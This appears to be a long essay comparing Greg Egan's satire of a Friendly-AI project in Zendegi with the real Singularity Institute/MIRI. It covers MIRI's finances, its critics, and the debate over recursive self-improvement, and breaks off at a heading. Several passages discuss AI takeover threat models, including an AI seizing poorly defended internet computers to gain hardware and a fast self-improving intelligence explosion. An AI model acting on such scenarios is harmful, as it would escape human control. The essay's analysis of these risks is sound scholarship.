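If Esch stated the Institute's views accurately, Bello would hear that each machine in the chain will be as benign as the first if the Project can solve a problem that nobody has solved, and that otherwise everyone will probably die. Bello might then ask why the Project is trying to build such a machine despite that risk.

The Institute did propose to build a Friendly AI. In a video posted online in 2011, quoted in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build one and then to build it. He described the reasoning behind the Institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In 2004 he had listed the steps: getting the funding, finding the people, solving the technical problems of AI and of Friendliness, and setting a superintelligence in motion, all before anyone else managed the easier version.

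The correction makes the Institute look far less naive but, if anything, more presumptuous. A few people in California intended to choose the procedure that would decide the future of everyone alive. Yudkowsky saw this problem and designed his procedure to keep the programmers from imposing their own values. But they would still have decided whose wishes to count and what it means to "know more", and nobody had asked them to. Egan's complaint to Blackford, that people wanted to hand the planet to a benign machine for fear of a hostile one, still applies after all the corrections.

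Egan also left out some good material. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky asks the reader to compare Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", and lists several ways to do it. He advises against arguing too much about what the machine should do, which he likens to planning the victory party before there is any prospect of winning the battle. An organisation that calmly described human extinction as an easier problem than its own would have been a funnier and more accurate target than Esch.

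### Five billion dollars

The novel depicts a confidence trick that turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". The Institute had to file tax returns, so readers can test this depiction against them.

The real organisation had very little money. In 2010 it took in $914,898 and spent $644,669, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. At that rate of spending, the five billion dollars Churchland gives in the novel would have lasted more than 7,700 years. From 2010 to 2024 the organisation spent about $53 million in total, around one per cent of that amount.

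The salaries were modest too. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff and published his notes. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer around $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Several others worked for room and board, some of them plus $1,500 a month. Peter Thiel had provided $250,000 of the previous year's income, so the Institute did depend heavily on one rich donor.

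Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let the Institute do more. The staff said they had no immediate plans for the extra money, but thought a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the right team. A swindler would hardly have given that answer to someone whose recommendation could bring in new donors.

An outsider who examined the Institute's returns for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether to donate came to a similar view in *SIAI* (2011), a post on LessWrong. The author had expected the Institute to be losing money, but found a surplus in all but one year, though the reserves covered less than a year's spending. Payments to officers had fallen for several years while the Institute's activities expanded. The author thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer in industry, and decided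 to donate.

The returns show only one clear case of dishonesty, and the Institute was the victim. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and took legal action to recover the money. The theft reflects poorly on the Institute's controls, but it differs from what Egan's Project does to Churchland.

The charge of "empty verbiage" is harder to dismiss. *SIAI* lists five papers for 2009, on subjects such as forecasting, arms control and the ethics of machines, and researchers presented most of them at conferences on computing and philosophy. There were also five talks, four of them at the Institute's own Summit. Yudkowsky finished his long series of blog posts on rationality that year, and many people valued it. But none of this was a design for a Friendly AI, or obviously close to one. Yudkowsky had earlier begun creating a programming language, Flare,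 but dropped it after deciding it addressed the wrong problem.

In 2024 the organisation, by then called MIRI, paid Yudkowsky about $600,000, and executive compensation made up 48 per cent of its spending. It could afford this because donors had given it more than $25 million in 2021, and it was drawing on those savings, spending $6.5 million in 2024 against an income of $1.5 million. These figures support the line about padded salaries better than any that Egan could have seen. Even so, a high salary doesn't show that someone is lying about his beliefs, and Yudkowsky had been saying much the same things when he was paid $80,000.

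### A critic who took the subject seriously

In June 2010, when *Zendegi* came out in London, Karnofsky gave his first opinion of the Institute on GiveWell's blog (2010). He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and wrote that "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he thought the Institute was not a strong choice for donors.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He first supposed that the Institute's researchers had built an extremely powerful AI and had what they considered an airtight argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90 per cent. He compared this to cryptography, where experts keep finding mistakes in proofs of security after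 decades of practice. He argued that the proof could be wrong, as could the definition of safety it relies on or the machine's picture of the world. He added that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can try them out first, and that switching on such a machine would mean "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

This is a much better objection than Bello's, because it applies to what the Institute actually believed, which was that benevolence has to be engineered. The objection is that people may not be able to do this correctly at the first attempt. The Institute could reply that it planned for errors, since Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could recover from its programmers' mistakes. But the part responsible for the recovery would also have to work the first time.

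Karnofsky next complained that the Institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses actions and carries them out, and had neglected the possibility of a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores various routes and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to deceive anybody. He argued that a very powerful AI could work the same way, and that people could use it to test ideas about safety before they built anything that acted by itself. He quoted an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky held that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and noted that ordinary software works without goals.

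A plan that no human could have devised is much harder to check than a route, which a driver can judge at a glance, and people who rely on such plans would soon do whatever the tool suggested. Companies have also since put a great deal of effort into building AI agents, because customers want work done and not just described. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, but he thought anyone so reckless would not use a theory of Friendliness anyway.

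He also doubted that the future would resemble the Institute's picture closely enough for its theory to matter. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He had once said that working on it so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He concluded that the Institute's work would most probably have no effect, and that if it had any, it would make extinction more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

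His other complaints were about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and the two famous supporters people mentioned to him, Thiel and Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its views when he heard them speak. It published little for the size of its staff, who spent much of their time on things other than AI. It had passed up chances to test its abilities on something outsiders could judge, such as a useful commercial product. When its staff told him in 2011 that publishing knowledge of how to build AI could be dangerous, he answered that they could surely find something harmless, such as translation software.

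Yet Karnofsky thought the staff sincerely wanted to help the world as much as they could, and he liked that about them. He had spent more time examining the Institute than anyone else at GiveWell, and had no reason to flatter it. His judgement and the tax returns make the confidence trick a poor description of the real organisation.

### Arrogance

Karnofsky criticized an attitude at the Institute that *Zendegi* satirizes in a cruder form through Caplan. Many of the Institute's staff and supporters seemed to him to believe that they were unusually rational, and he knew of no good evidence for it. He found Yudkowsky's essays on rationality enjoyable and mostly correct, but noted that a person can write well about basketball without being able to play. He thought the Institute's belief in its own rationality made it too quick to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning, when it should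 have been improving its arguments.

The Institute's supporters had been discussing its apparent arrogance among themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in 2011, raised the issue in a LessWrong post, *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. In the Institute's defence, he cited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, as one of its achievements. A member of the site objected that it impresses only people who have read it, while papers in a mainstream journal raise someone's standing even with people who never read them. Another feared that the bad impression would put off good researchers who cared about their reputations.

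Egan himself came up in one of these arguments as an example of how to do better. A member quoted the mathematical physicist John Baez, who had written a paper on quantum gravity with Egan and called him "incredibly smart". Baez said Egan had found the approximation they needed for the central calculation. The member said that academics ought to be talking about Yudkowsky like this if he deserved it, and asked how a science fiction author had gained such a reputation. Somebody answered that Egan had published his results where scientists publish.

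I think this is the most accurate part of the satire, and the part the rationalists took best. Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's assessment and told him that his complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he described the changes he was making, and he later defended the Institute at greater length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. Yudkowsky also replied. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, the assessment became the most upvoted article ever posted on LessWrong, whereas Churchland's friends would not have welcomed someone who told them to keep their money.

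Karnofsky later ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI in spite of "strong reservations" about its research.

### From building it to stopping it

In 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of a worldwide decision not to build AI. As late as 2010, he and his colleagues wrote that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI would bring large benefits and competitive advantages.

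MIRI scaled back its plan to build a Friendly AI before giving it up. A participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* believes the change began around 2016. Until then, MIRI had aimed to build a machine that would look after humanity's wishes indefinitely. Afterwards it considered a more limited AI that would do one large thing to make the world safe and leave the rest to people. Another participant remembers discussions at MIRI about using such a machine to melt all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. When this person suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, they were told it had to be something much bigger.

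Members still disagree about how seriously MIRI meant to build a safe AI itself. One, who had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, had always understood that its main work was to find out how to give an AI safe goals, so that whoever built one could use the results. Others cited *Creating Friendly AI* and the video in which Yudkowsky said that "someone" was "us". The written record supports their view of the Institute that Egan was mocking, though its successor may have come to intend something different.

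MIRI then kept most of its research confidential for four or five years, and concluded that it was not going to succeed. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he wrote that he wasn't strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than the main alternative, improving human intelligence, and that he "may switch jobs" if someone found a good enough way to do that.

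In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument about goals is recognisably the one from 2001, but they reach the opposite conclusion about what to do. They argue that because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want the right things, nobody should build one, and governments should agree to prevent it. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, has argued for an international agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he says that people underestimate the gap between humans and a superintelligence. They imagine an Einstein who is good at everything, but he has in mind something closer to the difference between an ordinary person and a mouse.

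In practice, MIRI now largely accepts Karnofsky's first objection, that even a careful team would almost certainly get a Friendly AI wrong. It says this of every team, including its own. It still disagrees with Egan, who thought a superintelligent machine was a fantasy, because it thinks companies are close to building one.

MIRI has not renounced superintelligence for ever. Its *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for the previous year, still gives its mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". Some of its supporters hope that a ban would allow time to make people cleverer, and that those people could then solve the problem.

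## Whether self-improving machines could leave humans behind

MIRI now wants governments to ban a kind of machine that Egan treated as a fantasy. He doubted that any mind could have thoughts permanently beyond human understanding, and that a program rewriting itself would end up all-powerful. These doubts are separate, though people tend to conflate them. A machine could leave humans behind by thinking faster, without having any ideas they couldn't follow. And a machine that did have ideas beyond human understanding might still be unable to improve itself very much.

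### The Amiga and the notebook

Egan made his claim about understanding in *Aurealis*, after Blackford asked him about Freud's remark that science had repeatedly humbled humanity. Copernicus had moved us from the centre of the universe, and Darwin had put us among the animals. Egan thought this process had a limit, because humans had already crossed a threshold that puts them "on an equal footing with any other being who has mastered abstract reasoning".

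Egan took his argument from computing. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a short list of rules. A computer is Turing complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that such a machine can. To do this, it only needs to store symbols, change them and choose its next step by what it finds. It can then imitate any other computer by keeping a record of the other machine's state and working out, one instruction at a time, what that machine would do next. Egan could therefore say that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day.

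He suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. Other beings might think faster or know more facts, but they would use the same general-purpose tools. Aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation would have plenty to tell us, and we could understand it "given enough patience, and a very large notebook". This is cognitive universality, the claim that any mind capable of abstract reasoning can, with enough time and memory, understand whatever any other mind can.

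The comparison with computers is exact in one respect, because a person with pencil, paper and a set of instructions can do by hand whatever a computer does. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing this. If an alien's mind is a computation, as Egan thinks all minds are, a patient enough human could carry it out. But someone can carry out a calculation without understanding it. A person could work through a chess program's instructions on paper and beat a grandmaster without knowing that the game was chess. The philosopher John Searle used a similar case, a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook though he can't read the language, to argue that computers don't understand anything. Egan would reject that conclusion. Still, Turing completeness guarantees only that the human could produce the alien's answers, not that the human would understand why they were right.

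By a common estimate, a human brain performs about a million billion operations a second. A clerk doing one operation a second would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second of a person's thinking.

Egan therefore needs a stronger claim, that every difficult idea breaks down into steps a human can follow and then put back together. He has some evidence for it. Humans evolved to live in small bands, yet they have learned quantum mechanics, and students now learn in a term what took Newton years to work out. Egan told *Aurealis* that the "advanced" concepts of science mostly involve fairly simple manipulation of unfamiliar things, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics behind Einstein's theory of gravity. That is true of the science humans have managed to do so far, but it would not be very surprising if the science they have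 failed to do were different.

### Ants, earthworms and Einstein

Blackford posted the passage on his blog, in *Interview with Greg Egan*, and invited readers to discuss it. One reader objected that by the same reasoning earthworms should be able to understand us, since they have neurons and senses too. A reader on LessWrong imagined a human teaching an ant that had unlimited patience and a very large surface to mark with its chemical trails.

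Egan has an answer to both. Somebody might be able to wire an earthworm's neurons into a universal computer, but a living earthworm can't follow a list of instructions. Humans can, and Egan set his threshold at abstract reasoning, which neither the ant nor the worm is capable of. The LessWrong reader also asked whether the human would bother to teach the ant, what the human would choose to leave out, and which of the two would need the patience. These questions are harder to dismiss, because Egan's aliens will keep explaining for as long as we need, but a machine with something else to do might not.

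Another of Blackford's readers brought up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Understanding a complicated relationship seems to require keeping its parts in mind together, and a notebook stores the parts without increasing how many a person can think about at once. People get round this by naming a group of parts and treating it as a single item, so a chess master sees a castled king where a beginner sees five separate pieces. This works well for ideas that divide neatly, but whether all ideas do is an open question that Turing's mathematics can't settle.

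One reader defended Egan with an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could recognise something as thought if we had no way to translate it. This argument may rule out aliens whose thoughts are all unintelligible to us, but it still allows for aliens we could mostly understand who have some ideas that a human would need several lifetimes to learn.

The shrewdest commenter on the blog accepted nearly all of Egan's argument. The commenter agreed that Einstein had managed to explain his theories to other people, and that an alien somewhat cleverer than Einstein could presumably explain its theories to him. But the commenter had limited time, and so took little comfort in the idea that unlimited time would be enough to understand the physicist Edward Witten. The commenter also compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, which ran on the same hardware although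 Rybka played about 400 rating points better. By the standard formula, a player with that advantage scores about 91 per cent, so Chessmaster would have lost most of its games to Rybka even though both ran on a universal computer.

Yudkowsky had a reason to think that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. In the 2008 debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, that civilisation would have come first, and its members would be having the debate at a lower level of intelligence. Humans are therefore probably not much cleverer than a species has to be to build such a civilisation. This is compatible with Egan's threshold, but suggests we have only just crossed it.

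### A century in 53 minutes

Suppose Egan is right that no machine will ever have an idea a patient human couldn't learn. Suppose also that someone builds a machine that thinks exactly as well as a good human scientist, but a million times faster. It would do a century's thinking in about 53 minutes. If its makers asked it a question and came back twelve hours later, it could have done more than 1,300 years' thinking about the answer.

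Yudkowsky often used the figure of a millionfold speedup, which he based on hardware. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while transistors switch more than a million times faster. A program as good as a human mind wouldn't necessarily run a million times faster than one, because billions of neurons work at the same time and a computer might need most of its speed just to keep up with them. But even a machine with a thousandfold advantage would do nearly three years of thinking every day.

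A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would still have to wait for physical events. During an experiment that takes a day, it could do as much thinking as a person could in 2,700 years. Its speed would help most in mathematics, programming and planning, and much less in medicine or construction.

Machines would have other advantages that don't depend on deeper understanding. A company that had trained one excellent chemist in software could run a thousand copies of it the same afternoon, which could all share what they learned and work towards the same goal. Conquest among humans hasn't required greater intelligence either. The people Britain conquered in the nineteenth century were just as intelligent as the British and could have learned to build steamships given time, but Britain already had steamships and machine guns.

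Egan allowed for differences in speed when he excluded real-time events from his comparison of the Amiga and the iMac. That exception matters a great deal to someone trying to outbid a rival or stop it from doing something, though hardly at all to someone learning alien physics at leisure. So even if cognitive universality is true, it doesn't guarantee that humans will keep up with machines. Egan's case depends much more on his other doubt, about whether a machine could improve itself that far.

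### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Egan gave seed AI as one example of an SF-grade idea, meaning one that is merely possible in principle. Whether its self-improvement would keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each takes.

If a machine with a capability score of 100 gains 50 points from its first redesign, 25 from the second, and half as much from each later one as from the one before, its score approaches 200 but never passes it. If each redesign instead raises the current score by 50 per cent, the gains compound and the score grows without limit. Both machines would score 150 after the first redesign, so nobody could tell them apart at that point.

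| Redesigns completed | Score if each gain is half the last | Score if each gain is 50 per cent | Years passed if each takes two years | Years passed if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 175 | 225 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 197 | 759 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 5,767 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | just under 200 | 332,526 | 40 | just under 4 |

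The last column comes from a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. Suppose human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and programs running on those computers then take over the research. The programs now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

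The model breaks down before then. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes, and nobody can design and manufacture a chip in two minutes. If no doubling can take less than a month, the intervals shrink from 24 months to 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, and then stay at one month. The speed never becomes infinite, but once the interval reaches one month, it doubles twelve times a year, which multiplies it by 4,096.

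Economists often describe this kind of growth with the equation dA/dt = cA^r, where A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects further progress. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is below 1, it grows more slowly, and if r is even slightly above 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time.

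*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, although each new AI takes time to design and train. If every step takes the same amount of time, even accelerating growth never reaches infinity. For example, a score that starts at 1 and increases by its own square at each step goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, but it always stays finite. Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the time each step takes shrinks quickly towards zero.

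Few people, if any, expect literal infinity, but the distinction is useful because rejecting the most extreme curve doesn't by itself show that AI will develop at a comfortable pace. If machines made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the same mathematics with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. In Fermi's reaction, k reached 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. He could control it because about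 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from fragments that took a while to break up. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Fermi could predict roughly when his nuclear pile would sustain a chain reaction because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood intelligence nearly so well. He used k loosely for the return on investing intelligence in making more intelligence, and described what people who expected different values of k might argue.

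The case for a "fizzle", with k below 1, begins with how quickly many computing problems get harder. Each equal gain in performance might require ten times as much work as the last. If a million units of work produce 6 units of improvement, reinvesting those 6 raises the improvement only to 6.000003, so further reinvestment would add almost nothing. Someone could then build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the money, because the easy discoveries would be gone and a million such machines would accomplish only a little more than one.

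Yudkowsky called the case where k is slightly above 1 "combustion", and attributed this view roughly to Hanson. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and it has long grown roughly exponentially. In this view, AI would speed up that growth, perhaps until the economy doubled every month or year, but no single machine would contribute more than a small part of the total.

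Hanson had explained why in the 2008 debate, before Yudkowsky drew up his list. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists and that a company called UberTool wanted their money. UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, repeat the process many times, and emerge with costs so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

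Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers would be exceptionally useful for making better computer tools. The skilled team he assembled demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand astonished professionals in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users gathers over years. Engelbart's later organisation was called the Bootstrap Institute. Egan's use of "bootstrap" is probably a coincidence, since programmers have long used the word for a system that starts itself up.

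Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part. Better tools helped the team build better tools, but the people using them kept the same brains. He saw the same pattern throughout history. Evolution produced brains, which then produced science, but brains didn't redesign evolution and scientists didn't rewrite their own brains. Even the first person to discover a theorem about correct reasoning went on reasoning much as before. In his view, a self-improving AI would be the first designer that could redesign itself.

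In the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared earlier kinds of progress to a man who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. After fifty years the man has spent $25,000 and still has his original $10,000. If he had reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would have about $115,000.

Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence that the returns would not fall off sharply. Natural selection produced modern humans from small-brained ancestors without taking exponentially more time for each step, so intelligence didn't become drastically harder to improve as it approached our level. He also thought the visible flaws in human reasoning showed plenty of room for improvement.

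Hanson wasn't persuaded. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. He also found that Yudkowsky's account of history fitted the evidence badly. It implied that human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three changes seem to have been similar in size. Writing arrived at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farming. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again* ("foom" is a word for the sound of an intelligence explosion), he accepted that a machine's ability to redesign minds would be something new. But he argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone in the last few million years, and overall growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times.

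This is a reasonable starting point, but three jumps are very few to generalise from, and all happened while humans did the thinking. Hanson's criticism of the bumper is stronger. Flaws in human thought show that better minds are possible, but not that a machine could find the improvements quickly.

### How fast is fast?

According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson calculated that an insignificant machine's capability would have to grow by about twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, before it could take over the world. To do that in a week, it would have to double its capability roughly every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and a much smaller jump from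 there to advanced nanotechnology, which would make the rest possible. He also said that his argument would still matter if the process took two years.

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process feeding on itself should either peter out or explode. It would accelerate gently only if diminishing returns were exactly the right size. A commenter objected that the compound-interest equation in the post allows any rate of growth, 3 per cent a year as easily as 3 per cent a minute. Yudkowsky had already answered a similar complaint by saying that speeds comfortable for humans are a small part of the possible range, so a machine would probably be either much too slow to worry about or much too fast to follow.

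Another reader found the weak point in that reply. People would do all the early work on the AI, and it would depend on the human economy for parts and power even after it became very intelligent. Its progress would therefore start at human speed, whatever speeds were possible in principle. It might go faster later, but there could be years of warning first.

Yudkowsky's best answer in the post was that an AI might suddenly get much more hardware. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, and that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. If ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would have a larger effect. This was a good point in 2008, when a promising AI might have run on a small university cluster. Companies now train their models in the largest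 data centres they can build, which leaves less room for a sudden increase of that size.

Both men also misjudged how people would build capable AI. Hanson was sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and no leading system works like that. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to be enough to build a mind that learned from little data. The leading systems do learn in a general way, as he thought they should, but from immense quantities of text and code.

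### The eve of the novel's future

The second part of *Zendegi* begins in 2027, so events have nearly caught up with it. Iran held a parliamentary election in 2012, as in the novel, but no revolution followed. A real Human Connectome Project received US government funding in 2010, though its scans of living people showed bundles of nerve fibres rather than individual connections. The largest difference is in AI. In Egan's 2027, programmers give software human skills by copying them from brains, and general AI is still only something the Bootstrap Project promises. In reality, software trained without brain scans was doing original mathematics by the end of 2026.

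In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem unsolved since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that near the end "Claude far outpaced me", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

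The proof is a test of Egan's notebook. It first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the release, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The same reader could finish this version in three days, although understanding it would take longer. Nothing here suggests an idea that humans can't learn, so the evidence so far is consistent with cognitive universality. But the humans were learning what a machine had already done, which is the situation Egan's critics had warned about.

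The proof weakens Egan's dismissal of seed AI. Designing a better AI takes mathematics, programming and experiment, and in 2008 the idea that a program could contribute anything original to them was pure speculation. It is less clear how far this success will extend to other tasks. Proofs can be checked automatically and at once, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress has relied on training with rewards based on this kind of check. Performance may level off on tasks where answers cannot be scored automatically.

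There are some direct measurements of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual rules of thumb for training larger models would have predicted a slowdown.

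The start of an intelligence explosion might look like this, but so might a run of good ideas from human researchers, because we can't tell from the loss who or what lowered it. Even if machines did, one year of rising returns can't show that they will keep rising. In the table above, the machine that stalls at 200 and the one that reaches 332,526 have the same score after their first redesign.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. If people have to do a tenth of a job at their usual speed, the whole job can become only ten times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. That limit could disappear quite suddenly if machines learned to do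 the last tenth.

By the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The term here covers any use of AI to help build its successors, so the remark doesn't flatly contradict the October report. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without the overall pace increasing, particularly if the work is getting harder. The October figures are better evidence because they are more specific and less flattering to the company.

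Forecasters have reacted very differently to the same year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

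Forecasts are weak evidence about the future, but these two show how much the argument has changed since Egan mocked it. Patel's date falls within the five years that Esch, the Bootstrap Project's spokesman, asks for in the novel. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, gives a one-in-five chance to something Egan presented as a delusion of the credulous. One in five is still far below "overwhelmingly likely", the belief Egan attacked in *Aurealis*, and neither forecast implies omnipotence, because a machine that is better than every expert may still have to wait for experiments, factories and electricity.

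Esch's claim that the machine will control the planet within two or three hours has gained the least support. The advances of 2026 came from several competing companies over many months, much as Hanson would have expected, and each new model still took time to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long they take to develop each generation. If the intervals fell from months to days and the gains did not shrink, Egan's satire of the timetable would also begin to seem dated.

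## Whether small chances of vast outcomes should direct money and work

Egan had ridiculed people who thought a self-improving machine was overwhelmingly likely. But someone who thought it was only possible could still argue that, with so much at stake, preventing a bad one deserved money and effort ahead of everything else. Egan attacked that argument in 2011 on the blog of his co-author, the physicist John Baez.

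### The interview on Azimuth

In the summer of 2010 Baez decided to leave pure mathematics and quantum gravity for something more practical, and he began interviewing people to help him work out what. He talked to Yudkowsky that autumn and published the conversation in three parts the next year, in the series *This Week's Finds* on his blog, Azimuth. He was distressed that people with different ideas about the future, including environmentalists, did most of their serious thinking among those who already agreed with them.

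Yudkowsky told him to look for a problem with high stakes and a very uncertain outcome, where there was some way to influence that outcome and few other people were trying. He thought no other problem realistically rivaled keeping a self-improving AI's goals stable. But he complained that people would sooner support the "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens", an invented charity, unless they understood why the more appealing choice was wrong.

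In the last part, Baez asked Yudkowsky about environmentalism and the risks of AI. He replied in terms of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the central passage. Yudkowsky compared a hypothetical environmentalist's large chance of raising the share of species that survive the century from 80 to 95 per cent with a tiny chance of moving history from a "boring" course, where intelligent life dies out or the wrong sort of AI improves itself, to an "interesting" one. He thought the tiny chance was worth so much more that the two were "just about impossible to trade off".

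Yudkowsky also argued that millions of bright people were already working on the environment, so Baez would make less difference there than in a nearly empty field. This argument doesn't depend on a vast future or a tiny probability, and it seems to have been the one that persuaded Baez. A LessWrong reader guessed that Baez had said "Ably argued!" and gone back to his daily pursuits. Baez replied that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense", and that whatever he did instead should be new and use the mathematics he had spent forty years learning. He followed Yudkowsky's advice about crowded fields but did not take up his cause. *What To Do*, a post from April 2011, describes one result, a general theory of networks that Baez hoped would help people understand complex systems.

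Another participant in the discussion objected that the two causes aren't separate, because global warming's effects on human society will also affect the chance of extinction. The principle may therefore be clear, but its application is "very murky". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) questions the principle itself. It argues that many actions could make the distant future better or worse without changing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Concentrating only on that risk would make sense if likely futures divided sharply into very good and very poor ones, as Yudkowsky's interesting and boring histories do.

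### Egan's comments

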